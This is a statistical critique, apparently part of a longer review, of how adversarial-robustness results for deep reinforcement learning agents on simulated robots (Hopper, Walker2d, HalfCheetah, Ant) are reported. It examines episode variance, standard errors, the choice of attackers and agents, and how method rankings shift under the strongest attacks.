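### The spread is largest for partly robust agents

If the mixture account is right, the standard deviation should first rise and then fall as agents become more robust. The 2021 strongest-attack results for Ant and HalfCheetah show this pattern. The table below, with data from Zhang and colleagues, lists the seven agents for each robot in order of attacked return.

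| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −872 ± 436 | −672 ± 100 | −513 ± 104 | 33 ± 327 | 716 ± 256 | 2,511 ± 1,117 | 3,765 ± 101 |
| HalfCheetah | −886 ± 30 | −660 ± 218 | 447 ± 192 | 2,170 ± 2,097 | 2,485 ± 1,488 | 3,028 ± 23 | 4,806 ± 603 |

On Hopper, the standard deviation rises with the attacked return, but none of the seven agents is robust enough for it to fall again. The four agents with attacked returns below 1,000 have standard deviations of 7 to 48, while the three above 1,000 have standard deviations of 191, 791 and 802. The pattern is weak on Walker2d because every agent has a standard deviation above 500, although the undefended agent has the smallest.

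These comparisons mix different training methods and attackers, but the same paper also tests a single method, ATLA with memory and the SA-PPO penalty, under RS at five points during training. On Hopper, the attacked return was 716 ± 82 after a fifth of the training and 3,181 ± 634 after four fifths. On Walker2d, it rose from 882 ± 269 to 3,239 ± 894 by the end. In both cases the agent became more robust, but its returns varied more. On Ant, by contrast, the attacked return rose from 216 to 4,136 while the standard deviation never exceeded 241.

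The earlier results from Zhang and colleagues, published in 2020, are also mixed. On Walker2d under RS, undefended PPO scored 914 ± 54, while one version of SA-PPO scored 2,606 ± 1,256. On Hopper, however, two versions of SA-PPO scored 1,403 ± 55 and 1,236 ± 50 under the same attack. The damage an attack does to a partly robust agent can vary widely between episodes, but it can also be limited and similar every time.

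### What recordings of individual episodes show

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) observed failures directly. They changed the policy's parameters by a single training update, rather than attacking its observations, and measured how the return changed. Their policies and simulator were deterministic, and each run began from the same state, so every difference in return came from the update.

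The study covered 600 policies, taken from ten points in each of 20 training runs for each of three algorithms, including PPO. For each policy, the researchers tried 1,000 updates and ran each updated policy for up to 1,000 steps. They measured how often the return fell below half of its most common value. This rarely or never happened for many policies, but for others it happened after up to roughly 10% of the updates. Policies with the same average return could have very different spreads. In one Hopper example, the policy with the wider spread had a curved, sometimes faster gait that was prone to failure, while the steadier policy hopped upright.

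Rahn and colleagues found that the low returns came mainly from sudden failures in otherwise normal runs, rather than from a slow decline in performance. They paired successful and failing runs from the same original policy. The two robots in a pair collected reward at nearly identical rates until one made a sudden misstep. On Walker2d, the misstep ended the episode, and images of one pair show similar gaits until just before the fall. Results on Hopper and Ant were broadly similar.

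This is good evidence that small disturbances can split similar runs into successes and failures. It is less direct evidence about attacks, because an update changes the policy once, while an attacker picks a new harmful perturbation at every step. The researchers also chose policies they knew could fail, so the pairs show how failures happen but not how common they are. The distributions they measured mostly had one main peak and a long tail of low returns, which fits a mixture of many successes and few failures, and an attack that succeeds half the time would produce a different shape.

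### HalfCheetah has no falls to end the episode

HalfCheetah's episodes all have the same length, so survival time can't explain the spread in its returns. Rahn and colleagues found that in failing runs, the robot got stuck in states with little reward. In some of these runs, it later recovered and earned reward at the normal rate again. The return therefore depends on when the robot gets stuck and for how long, much as Hopper's return depends on when it falls.

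A mix of unharmed and failed episodes could explain the largest standard deviation in the 2021 results from Zhang and colleagues. Their ATLA agent with a feedforward network (one without memory) scored 5,417 ± 49 on HalfCheetah without an attack and 2,170 ± 2,097 under the RS attack. If some episodes were unharmed and the rest all had the same low return, the mean and standard deviation under attack imply that about 29% were unharmed and that the low return was about 816. The robot collects that much reward in about 150 steps of normal running, so in a typical failed episode it would have got stuck early and never recovered.

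The size of the standard deviation also suggests two clusters. A distribution with a single peak can't have a standard deviation larger than a third of its range. With a single peak, a standard deviation of 2,097 would therefore require returns to span about 6,300 points, from the clean return down to about −870. Some episodes would have to involve sustained backward running, which is more typical of SA-RL than of RS. The estimate from 50 episodes is too rough to prove that there are two clusters, but they are the more natural explanation.

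SA-RL affected the same agent differently, cutting its return by half in practically every episode, to 2,709 ± 80. If the attack had left some episodes unharmed and badly harmed the others, the same average would have come with a standard deviation above 2,000. SA-PPO on HalfCheetah was just as consistent, falling from 3,632 ± 20 without an attack to 3,028 ± 23 under SA-RL, so an attack can evidently slow a robot down without stopping it.

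### Where the mixture account falls short

Some agents' returns vary just as much without an attack. On Hopper, the feedforward ATLA agent tested by Zhang and colleagues had a clean return of 2,559 ± 958. Under the SA-RL attack it scored 976 ± 40, which is worse but far more consistent. The formula fits this result if the agent sometimes fell on its own and the attack made it fall every time. In that case, the large spread in the clean return reflects an unreliable gait, and not all of the variation that remains when such an agent is attacked can be attributed to the attack.

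Returns can also vary among failed episodes. Undefended PPO on Walker2d scored 1,086 ± 516 under SA-RL, against a clean return of 4,472, so few of its episodes can have come close to a full clean run. Much of the spread probably comes from falls at different moments. This spread corresponds to the $\sigma_L$ term in the longer formula.

For SA-PPO on Walker2d, the explanation may depend on the attack. Under MAD, its mean return was 3,668, with a standard deviation of 1,789. If its successful episodes earned 4,875, its average under the critic attack, then about 69% succeeded and the rest ended near 1,016. A single-peaked distribution could have a standard deviation this large only if returns spanned nearly 5,400 points, which is more than this agent is likely to earn in a full episode. A mix of early falls and full episodes is therefore a good explanation.

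Under SA-RL, the same agent scored 2,908 ± 1,136. If that average came only from full episodes and early falls that scored about 500 points, the standard deviation would be nearly 2,200, almost twice the published figure. So the falls must have come later or at widely scattered times, or the attack must also have slowed the robot.

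## What does the figure after ± describe, and what does it leave out?

In most robustness tables, the figure after ± is the standard deviation of one agent's returns over repeated episodes against one attacker. It describes how much the return varies when the same robot starts from slightly different positions. It leaves out the variation from training another attacker of the same family or retraining the agent with a new random seed, both of which heavily affect a comparison of training methods.

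### Three layers of variation

Suppose a researcher trains an agent $G$ with some method, trains an attacker $A$ against it, runs one episode and records the return $R$. The law of total variance, a standard identity in probability theory, splits the variance of a quantity into the average variance inside groups and the variance of the group averages. Applying it once to agents and once to the attackers of each agent gives

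$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid G,A)\big]}_{\text{episodes}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[R\mid G,A]\mid G)\big]}_{\text{attackers}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid G]\big)}_{\text{agents}}$$

The episode term measures how much returns vary between episodes when the agent and attacker stay fixed. The attacker term measures how much an agent's average return changes from one attacker to the next. The agent term measures how much that average differs between training runs. The published ± estimates $\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid G,A)}$ for one agent and one attacker, so it contains no information about the attacker or agent terms.

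Write $\sigma_E^2$, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_G^2$ for the episode, attacker and agent terms. If a study trains $g$ agents, trains $a$ attackers against each and runs $n$ episodes for every pair, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_G^2}{g}+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{g\,a}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{g\,a\,n}$$

Running more episodes shrinks only the last term. The table below compares the uncertainty from episodes alone with the full uncertainty, using the invented values $\sigma_E=1000$, $\sigma_A=500$ and $\sigma_G=800$.

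| Agents | Attackers per agent | Episodes per pair | Uncertainty from episodes alone | Full uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 141 | 954 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 32 | 944 |
| 10 | 1 | 50 | 45 | 302 |

Training ten agents instead of one cuts the full uncertainty by two thirds, while running 20 times as many episodes barely reduces it. Taking the lowest result over attackers instead of an average adds other errors, but the variation between agents remains in both cases.

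### Episodes: standard deviation against standard error

Zhang and colleagues published two Walker2d results in 2021 that are easy to misread. Under the strongest attack on each agent, over 50 episodes, SA-PPO scored 2,908 ± 1,136 and ATLA with a feedforward network scored 2,213 ± 915. The two ranges, 1,772 to 4,044 and 1,298 to 3,128, overlap widely, so a reader might conclude that the agents are about equally good. But the ranges describe single episodes. The uncertainty of an average is the standard error, which for $n$ independent episodes is

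$$\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation. This gives 1,136/√50 ≈ 161 for SA-PPO and 915/√50 ≈ 129 for ATLA. The standard error of the difference is √(161² + 129²) ≈ 206, and the difference itself is 695, or 3.4 standard errors. An approximate 95% interval runs from 290 to 1,100. Against these two attackers, the SA-PPO agent is clearly better than the ATLA agent.

The standard deviation matters to someone who plans to run this particular SA-PPO agent, since a single episode could go very badly, but finding out which agent has the higher average requires the standard error. With 1,000 episodes instead of 50, the standard deviation would stay near 1,136, but the standard error would fall to about 36.

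Andam and colleagues run 1,000 episodes per attack, with 50 episodes for each of 20 seeds. They use these seeds to evaluate a finished agent, not to train 20 separate ones. Dividing the published ± by √1,000 gives the standard error of an ordinary mean, which isn't exactly the uncertainty of the interquartile mean reported beside it.

The standard deviation is also only an estimate, and 50 episodes may be too few to estimate it well when failures are rare. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues reported the clean return of one HalfCheetah agent, trained using ATLA with memory and the SA-PPO penalty, in two tables. The main table gives 6,157 ± 852, and a table of training checkpoints gives 6,300 ± 261. Both entries seem to describe the same finished agent, because the returns under RS match exactly. A single bad episode could explain the difference in clean returns. If 49 episodes earned about 6,280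 and one earned about 230, the average would be close to 6,157 and the standard deviation close to 852.

### Attackers: the same agent can look much weaker

The standard error of 161 for SA-PPO on Walker2d assumes that the attacker stays the same. The 2020 results from Zhang and colleagues include an SA-PPO agent on Walker2d with a clean return of 4,486.6 ± 60.7. The 2021 table has 4,487 ± 61, which would be a strange coincidence for two different agents. Yet the attacked returns are far apart:

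| Attack on SA-PPO, Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | Year | Return |
|---|---|---|
| RS | 2020 | 2,168 ± 665 |
| RS combined with MAD | 2020 | 2,076 ± 667 |
| RS | 2021 | 3,808 ± 138 |
| SA-RL | 2021 | 2,908 ± 1,136 |
| PA-AD | 2021 | 1,042 ± 153 |

The two RS results differ by 1,640 points, about 17 times the standard error of their difference, although the 2021 paper describes the same 30 settings for RS as the 2020 paper. Different random seeds or changes in the code could explain the gap. If the agent is the same, the headline return of 2,908 was already more than 800 points too high when it appeared, because an attack from the previous year had found a lower return. Sun and colleagues then used PA-AD to lower the return by another 1,000 points.

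Attackers within a family can differ in their settings, their random seed or both, and Andam and colleagues varied both. Their grids contain 144 settings for RS, 200 for SA-RL and 432 for PA-AD, with three seeds per setting, which makes 2,328 attackers per agent. This search could show how much of the variation comes from settings and how much from luck in training the attacker. But the results table gives only the lowest return for each family, so readers can't tell whether hundreds of attackers came close to it or just one.

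### Agents: what changes when training starts again

*Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2018) includes a well-known demonstration of variation between runs. The researchers trained ten HalfCheetah agents with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, using identical settings and different random seeds. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each. The two averages differed enough to look like results from two different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such a gap can arise, but not how often. Although the agents were not attacked, the same problem applies to attacked returns.

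Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the variation between training runs. They trained undefended PPO and its defended version, SA-PPO, at least 15 times each on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid (a two-legged robot with 376 observed values), then attacked every agent. Their box plots show the median, quartiles and extremes of the returns across agents. Under the strongest attack, the median and both quartiles were higher for SA-PPO. They repeated the experiment with 11 runs per method for DDPG, whose policy outputs a single action instead of a distribution, and found the same advantage for the defended version on five tasks.

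This is much better evidence about a training method than any single row with a ±, because the improvement appears across most runs. But the result depends on the attacks available in 2020, which did not include SA-RL or PA-AD. A stronger attack might have narrowed the gap or widened the spread between agents.

The paper's appendix also contains box plots that look almost identical to the plots of repeated training but show 50 episodes of a single agent, so a reader needs the caption to tell them apart. A tall box in these single-agent plots means that the agent behaves erratically under attack. In the plots of repeated training, each data point is one agent's average, so a tall box means that the method produces agents of uneven quality.

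The standard deviation over episodes can change from run to run, so a single ± figure doesn't describe a training method in general. For undefended PPO on Walker2d, the 2020 paper reports a clean return of 4,620 ± 38, and Zhang and colleagues report 4,472 ± 635 in 2021, with the same training settings and number of steps. The averages are similar, but the second standard deviation is about 17 times as large. The first agent walked reliably, while the second must have failed in some episodes.

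When training stops can also affect the reported return. The 2021 checkpoints for ATLA with memory and the SA-PPO penalty include a Hopper agent whose return under the RS attack fell from 3,181 to 2,244 in the last fifth of training. The standard error of the difference is about 125, so random variation between episodes can't explain the drop. Some of the drop may come from the search for attackers, which can find a more effective attack against one checkpoint than another.

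For the Walker2d comparison between SA-PPO and ATLA, this means that a clear difference between two agents may not be a difference between two methods. Treat each agent for the moment as a single random run, and suppose that both methods have the same between-run standard deviation $\sigma_G$. The uncertainty of the difference then becomes

$$\sqrt{2\sigma_G^2+206^2}$$

The gap of 695 is at least twice this uncertainty only if $\sigma_G$ is below about 200. If $\sigma_G$ is 500, the uncertainty is 737, which is larger than the gap. The 2021 table doesn't report $\sigma_G$. However, researchers didn't choose its agents at random, and how they chose them affects what the gap can mean.

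### Rules for choosing the agent

Most studies train several agents per method but report only one, and their rules for choosing it differ.

| Study | Runs per method | Basis for the choice | Agent reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 (SA-DDPG) | 11 | return under the strongest attack | median |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 (ATLA) | 21 | lowest return under random, critic, MAD and RS | median, then attacked with SA-RL |
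| Sun and colleagues (PA-ATLA) | 21 | robustness | median |
| *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* | 17 | performance | median |
| Andam and colleagues | sweep over settings, three training seeds | clean return, then 40 RS attackers, then the full set of attacks | best under attack |

The SA-DDPG rule is the simplest. The researchers attacked all 11 agents and reported the one with the median attacked return. Because the agents are ranked by the same quantity the table reports, the result is a true median for the attacks used and favours neither lucky nor unlucky runs.

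In the ATLA paper, Zhang and colleagues saved compute by ranking the 21 agents for each method and task with four less demanding attacks and using SA-RL only on the median agent. Using SA-RL on every agent would have meant training 100 to 200 attackers per agent, or 2,100 to 4,200 for each method and task. But the median agent under the four ranking attacks may not be the median under SA-RL. On HalfCheetah, the lowest return under the ranking attacks was 2,899 for undefended PPO with memory and 2,170 for feedforward ATLA. Under SA-RL the order reversed, with −886 for PPO and 2,709 for ATLA. Those agents come from different methods, and reversals may be less common among runs of the same method. When they occur, the reported agent could be better or worse than the true median, so selecting agents this way adds noise without an obvious bias in either direction.

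The choice of settings can introduce a small upward bias earlier in the process. For SA-PPO, the researchers trained 21 agents at each candidate penalty strength and kept the strength whose median agent did best under attack. Using the median limits the effect of a lucky seed, but the best of several medians will still tend to be somewhat too high, especially for a method with many settings to try.

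Sun and colleagues report the agent of "medium robustness" among 21, but in describing this rule they don't say which attack they used to rank the agents. This matters for PA-ATLA, because its agents could rank differently under PA-AD than under SA-RL. The SA-PPO and ATLA rows in the same table repeat the 2021 figures for the older attacks, so those agents were chosen in the earlier selection, before PA-AD existed.

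Andam and colleagues first select agents by clean return from a sweep over training settings, then drop those that do poorly against 40 RS attackers. They test the remaining agents against the full set of attacks and report the best one in the table. Choosing the best agent in this last step raises the reported return. If agents' attacked returns follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_G$, the best of three lies on average 0.85 $\sigma_G$ above the mean, the best of ten 1.54 $\sigma_G$ and the best of 21 about 1.89 $\sigma_G$.

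The same paper contains a small real example. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial have a tolerance setting, the largest loss of return under attack that training should accept. Andam and colleagues tested values of 10%, 20% and 50% and published the returns under RS:

| Method and task | 10% | 20% | 50% | Best minus middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaC-SA, HalfCheetah | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 | 326 |
| RaC-SA, Hopper | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 | 169 |
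| RaC-SA, Walker2d | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 | 294 |
| RaC-Radial, HalfCheetah | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 | 911 |
| RaC-Radial, Hopper | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 | 130 |
| RaC-Radial, Walker2d | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 | 66 |

In all six cases, the RS return in the main results table matches the best of the three results. Choosing the best result instead of the middle one adds between 66 and 911 points. These differences come from settings as well as chance. Tuning a setting is a legitimate part of developing a method, and the rival methods also had sweeps. Still, the main table shows each method's returns after a successful search, so someone who trains a single agent with a reasonable tolerance should expect a lower return.

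The initial choice by clean return can work in the opposite direction, because it may discard an agent that runs more slowly but resists attacks well. On Walker2d, WocaR-RL and SA have the two highest clean returns in the 2026 table (6,403 and 6,129) and the two lowest worst attacked returns of all eight methods (185 and 401). Discarding slower, sturdier agents would produce this pattern, but the methods themselves could also explain it. The overall bias of the procedure is therefore uncertain, even though its last step clearly favours high attacked returns.

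Reporting the best agent also favors methods whose results vary more between runs. Suppose method A has an average attacked return of 3,000 with a between-run standard deviation of 200, while method B has an average of 2,700 with a standard deviation of 800. With one run each, A has the higher return about 64% of the time. With the best of ten runs, A averages about 3,310 and B about 3,930, so B looks much better.

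This rule is defensible when a team intends to train many agents and deploy the best one, but readers need to know how many candidates the team tried. The final test should also use attackers that played no part in the choice. Otherwise an agent can win because the search happened to miss the attackers that would have beaten it. Testing each finalist against 2,328 attackers makes such a failure less likely but can't rule it out.

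WocaR-RL's attacked returns can change greatly when others retrain it under different rules. The version in the 2025 paper includes a penalty like SA-PPO's, so its closest counterpart in the 2026 table is "WocaR-RL + SA". The worst attacked returns on Hopper are nearly equal, at 1,171 in 2025 and 1,151 in 2026, but they rise from 2,270 to 4,397 on HalfCheetah and from 1,064 to 4,444 on Walker2d. These increases came despite a larger set of attackers, so the choice of the best agent probably contributed, along with different training settings and the use of interquartile means.

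### The case for the median agent, and its limits

For a table with one agent per method, the median is the best of these choices. About half of all new runs should do at least as well, which gives other researchers a realistic target. Zhang and colleagues use it for reproducibility. The median also corresponds to an actual agent, unlike an average over agents, so the clean return and the attacked returns in a row can describe the same policy. Attacks that need a lot of compute also have to run against only one agent.

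The median is also more stable than a single random run. With normally distributed results, the median of 11 runs has a standard deviation of about 0.37 $\sigma_G$, and the median of 21 about 0.27 $\sigma_G$. If the SA-PPO and ATLA agents on Walker2d were true medians under the strongest attack, their gap of 695 would exceed twice its uncertainty for any $\sigma_G$ below roughly 730. For single random runs, the limit was 200. The real limit is probably between these two values, because the ranking used weaker attacks than the final test.

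The median agent doesn't show how much a method's results vary between training runs. Suppose that 11 of 21 agents score 3,000 under attack and the other ten score 200. The median is 3,000, the same as for a method whose agents all score 3,000. If one more agent scored 200, the median would drop to 200, so two studies of the same method can report very different medians. The ± beside the median doesn't reveal this, because it describes only the spread across that one agent's episodes. A reader who sees "median of 21 runs" above a table and a ± inside it can easily mistake the ± for the spread across the 21 runs.

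Medians from different research groups can also disagree. Sun and colleagues used PA-AD to attack the 2021 SA-PPO agent on Ant, which was the median of 21 agents, and measured a return of −1,296. The 2025 paper retrained the method 17 times and reported a return of 2,355 under the same attack family and budget. The standard errors from 50 episodes are about 131 and 229, far too small to explain the 3,651-point gap. The two groups may have used different penalty strengths, and their attackers certainly weren't identical.

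## How does using the strongest attack on each method change the ranking?

Most robustness papers rank training methods by the return under the strongest attack found, which may be Robust Sarsa (RS) for one agent and SA-RL for another. In the 2021 results from Zhang and colleagues, ranking by this return instead of the return under RS reverses the order of a quarter of all pairs of methods and changes the top method on two of the four robots.

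### Why agents face different attacks

The convention follows from the definition of the worst-case return, which takes the minimum over attackers separately for each policy.

Write $m_f(\pi)$ for the lowest average return that attack family $f$ achieved against policy $\pi$. Apart from sampling error, it exceeds the worst-case return by some gap $g_f(\pi)\ge 0$:

$$m_f(\pi)=J(\pi\circ\nu^*(\pi))+g_f(\pi)$$

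The difference between two agents under the same attack family is therefore

$$m_f(\pi_1)-m_f(\pi_2)=\big[J(\pi_1\circ\nu^*(\pi_1))-J(\pi_2\circ\nu^*(\pi_2))\big]+\big[g_f(\pi_1)-g_f(\pi_2)\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference in robustness. The second bracket favours the agent whose weaknesses attack family $f$ fails to find. Using each agent's lowest return across all attack families makes its gap as small as the experiments allow.

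A stronger attack can reverse the ranking of two methods. In 2021 results on HalfCheetah, an undefended PPO agent with memory had an average return of 4,768 under the MAD attack, while SA-PPO averaged 3,624. Under the stronger SA-RL attack, the undefended agent's return fell to −886 and SA-PPO's fell to 3,028.

The same problem arises within a single family. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the settings that produce the strongest attackers against one training method often produce weak ones against another. Training a new attacker for each agent is therefore not enough if every attacker uses the same settings.

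Agents' scores are comparable even when they come from different attacks, because every agent was tested against the same set of attacks with the same perturbation budget, and each score is an upper estimate of that agent's worst-case return.

More seriously, better estimates don't guarantee a better ranking. Suppose agent A has a worst-case return of 1,000 and agent B has one of 1,500. RS lowers A's return to 2,000 and B's to 2,200, which gives the right order. If SA-RL then finds B's true worst case but can't get A below 2,000, the minimums are 2,000 for A and 1,500 for B, and A is wrongly ranked first. The convention ranks agents reliably only if the search is about equally thorough for every agent.

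In 2021, Zhang and colleagues adapted their search for SA-RL attack settings to each agent. Against ATLA agents, they tried learning rates from 0.3 to 3 times those of the attacker used in training, and against other agents, 0.3 to 3 times the agent's own. Andam and colleagues used one grid of settings for every agent. A common grid is easier to check, but it may suit some agents better than others.

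### Two reversals in the 2021 results

The table below shows two pairs of agents whose order under RS differs from their order over all six attacks.

| Task | Agent | RS | SA-RL | Lowest over all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ATLA, feedforward | 2,329 ± 870 | 976 ± 40 | 976 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 1,130 ± 42 | 1,076 ± 791 | 1,076 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO with memory | 2,899 ± 2,006 | −886 ± 30 | −886 |
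| HalfCheetah | ATLA, feedforward | 2,170 ± 2,097 | 2,709 ± 80 | 2,170 |

On Hopper, ATLA leads SA-PPO by 1,199 points under RS, almost ten standard errors of the difference. Judged by RS alone, ATLA would look twice as robust. Under the strongest attack on each method, it trails by 100 points, which is less than one standard error, so the two are close to tied.

The HalfCheetah case is the other way round. PPO's lead under RS is only 1.8 standard errors, while its deficit over all attacks is about ten. The two final scores also come from different attacks, SA-RL for PPO and RS for ATLA. (These standard errors treat the chosen attackers as fixed, and picking the lowest result adds errors of its own.)

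Other methods also change rank. On Hopper, feedforward ATLA drops from first of seven under RS to fourth on the minimum, and an agent trained against the critic attack drops from fourth to last. On Walker2d, SA-PPO drops from first to third.

The paper's text states that feedforward ATLA outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but its table has SA-PPO ahead on both, by 1,076 to 976 and 2,908 to 2,213. Across the six attacks on these two robots, feedforward ATLA leads only under RS on Hopper. The claim would be correct for the version of ATLA with memory, which scored 1,224 and 3,219. The full results in the appendix agree with the main table, so the mistake is probably in the text.

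### Eight methods, three robots, three attacks

The September 2026 results from Andam and colleagues allow the same check on newer methods, with a much larger search for attackers. The tables below give interquartile means and standard deviations of episode returns. The lowest attacked return in each row is in bold. The last two columns rank the eight methods, first under RS alone and then by the bold figure. "SA" is PPO with the SA-PPO penalty.

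**HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15**

| Method | Clean | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD | Rank, RS | Rank, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 ± 412 | 401 ± 252 | **−89 ± 162** | 51 ± 903 | 8 | 8 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 ± 97 | **4,397 ± 67** | 4,469 ± 156 | 4,458 ± 205 | 5 | 4 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 ± 68 | **4,670 ± 204** | 4,698 ± 174 | 4,872 ± 384 | 3 | 2 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 ± 522 | **4,028 ± 533** | 4,037 ± 472 | 4,033 ± 536 | 6 | 5 |
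| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 ± 143 | **4,614 ± 130** | 4,620 ± 137 | 4,780 ± 475 | 4 | 3 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 ± 54 | 4,681 ± 74 | **3,728 ± 1,195** | 4,510 ± 1,511 | 2 | 7 |
| SA | 4,903 ± 36 | **3,796 ± 92** | 3,940 ± 601 | 3,797 ± 41 | 7 | 6 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 ± 76 | **4,802 ± 93** | 4,818 ± 82 | 4,831 ± 88 | 1 | 1 |

RaC-Radial has the highest clean return on HalfCheetah and the second highest under the RS attack, 67 points ahead of RADIAL + SA. The SA-RL attack reduces RaC-Radial's return to 3,728, while RADIAL + SA stays above 4,600. When the methods are ranked by their minimum return across attacks, RaC-Radial is seventh of eight. It is 886 points behind RADIAL + SA and also below plain RADIAL, the method it was meant to improve.

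**Hopper, ε = 0.075**

| Method | Clean | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD | Rank, RS | Rank, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 3,317 ± 1 | **596 ± 499** | 761 ± 60 | 727 ± 150 | 8 | 8 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 3,147 ± 712 | **1,151 ± 48** | 1,280 ± 97 | 1,218 ± 196 | 5 | 3 |
| RaC-Mono | 2,782 ± 36 | **1,157 ± 190** | 1,217 ± 200 | 1,366 ± 299 | 4 | 2 |
| RADIAL | 3,487 ± 76 | **859 ± 52** | 888 ± 118 | 937 ± 162 | 7 | 7 |
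| RADIAL + SA | 2,877 ± 537 | 1,057 ± 964 | **1,054 ± 864** | 1,054 ± 940 | 6 | 6 |
| RaC-Radial | 2,617 ± 692 | 1,526 ± 266 | **1,487 ± 314** | 1,525 ± 254 | 1 | 1 |
| SA | 3,555 ± 5 | 1,363 ± 265 | **1,128 ± 917** | 1,140 ± 656 | 2 | 4 |
| RaC-SA | 2,276 ± 857 | 1,226 ± 918 | **1,074 ± 717** | 1,112 ± 644 | 3 | 5 |

On Hopper, RaC-Radial ranks first under all three attacks. The order of the other methods changes with the attack, but those ranked second to sixth by minimum return are only 103 points apart, so their exact order means little.

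**Walker2d, ε = 0.05**

| Method | Clean | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD | Rank, RS | Rank, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 6,403 ± 294 | **185 ± 1,907** | 257 ± 1,603 | 284 ± 2,294 | 8 | 8 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,800 ± 161 | **4,444 ± 842** | 4,470 ± 181 | 4,466 ± 149 | 3 | 2 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,434 ± 678 | 2,667 ± 1,501 | 3,108 ± 1,354 | **1,603 ± 1,336** | 5 | 5 |
| RADIAL | 3,114 ± 188 | **543 ± 658** | 792 ± 408 | 824 ± 425 | 7 | 6 |
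| RADIAL + SA | 4,588 ± 710 | 4,134 ± 851 | 4,118 ± 561 | **3,977 ± 1,357** | 4 | 3 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,585 ± 497 | 4,849 ± 2,002 | 4,845 ± 1,791 | **4,644 ± 1,333** | 2 | 1 |
| SA | 6,129 ± 883 | 803 ± 1,691 | **401 ± 2,097** | 591 ± 2,123 | 6 | 7 |
| RaC-SA | 5,763 ± 582 | 4,858 ± 1,823 | **3,866 ± 1,335** | 4,338 ± 1,614 | 1 | 4 |

On Walker2d, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial are effectively tied under RS, nine points apart. When methods are ranked by their minimum return across attacks, RaC-Radial moves up to first and RaC-SA falls to fourth, because SA-RL lowers RaC-SA's return by almost 1,000 points more than RS does.

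Andam and colleagues conclude that the RaC family is the most robust on every robot. This holds for the minimum and in each of the nine attack columns. However, the family includes three of the eight methods, and none of the three ranks first on every robot. RaC-SA ranks first on HalfCheetah but fifth on Hopper, while RaC-Radial ranks first on Hopper and Walker2d but seventh on HalfCheetah. The table is therefore less helpful for choosing one method for a new robot than the conclusion about the family suggests.

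Another of their conclusions holds under all three attacks. Adding the SA-PPO penalty to RADIAL or WocaR-RL raised the attacked return in all 18 comparisons (two methods, three robots and three attacks).

### The attack that wins most often can give the worst ranking

RS produced the lowest return in 13 of the 24 rows, and PA-AD did so only on Walker2d. But in 11 rows the returns under the two strongest attacks differ by less than 50 points, so these counts are less conclusive than they seem.

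The rankings suggest that RS is not the best choice for a laboratory that can run only one attack. The next table shows how many pairs of methods tested on the same robot have a different order under one attack than on the minimum.

| Results | Pairs | RS alone | SA-RL alone | PA-AD alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 84 | 21 | 1 | not tested |
| *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, 2025 | 40 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
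| Andam and colleagues, 2026 | 84 | 13 | 1 | 5 |

In 2026, RS was the strongest attack most often, but its ranking was the furthest from the ranking by minimum return. The same was true of PA-AD in 2025. The accuracy of an attack's ranking depends less on how often it is the strongest than on how much it overestimates a method's robustness when it isn't. In 2026, RS overestimated RaC-Radial's return on HalfCheetah by 953 points and RaC-SA's on Walker2d by 993, enough to move both above methods with similar returns.

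SA-RL overestimated RaC-Mono on Walker2d by 1,505 points, a bigger error than either. This changed no ranks because the next method above RaC-Mono was more than 700 points away and the next below it more than 2,000. SA-RL's near-perfect record in 2021 and 2026 was therefore partly luck, and in 2025 it did slightly worse than RS. These counts include pairs only a few points apart, so some of the changes are probably noise. But researchers could not have used the three sets of results to tell in advance which single attack to trust.

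### Minimum or average?

Sun and colleagues published returns under every attack but chose the most robust agent by the average over five attacks. In most cases the minimum would have given the same answer. Their own method, PA-ATLA, leads on both measures on all four robots. The two measures disagree about second place on Walker2d:

| Agent | Random | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD | Average | Lowest |
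|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 | 3,259 | 1,042 |
| ATLA with memory and SA penalty | 3,927 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 | 3,178 | 1,224 |

SA-PPO has the higher average and ATLA the higher minimum. SA-PPO leads on the average because of random noise, under which it scored 940 points more than ATLA. Without that column, ATLA would have the higher average, 2,990 to 2,856, and the minimums would stay the same. ATLA's lead on the minimum is also uncertain, at only about 1.6 standard errors.

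Adding a weak attack usually raises an agent's average return over attacks, so an easier evaluation can make the agent look more robust. The minimum return falls if the added attack is stronger than all the others and otherwise stays the same. The average can also hide a complete failure. SA-PPO's return on Ant averaged 2,855 over the five attacks but fell to −1,296 under PA-AD.

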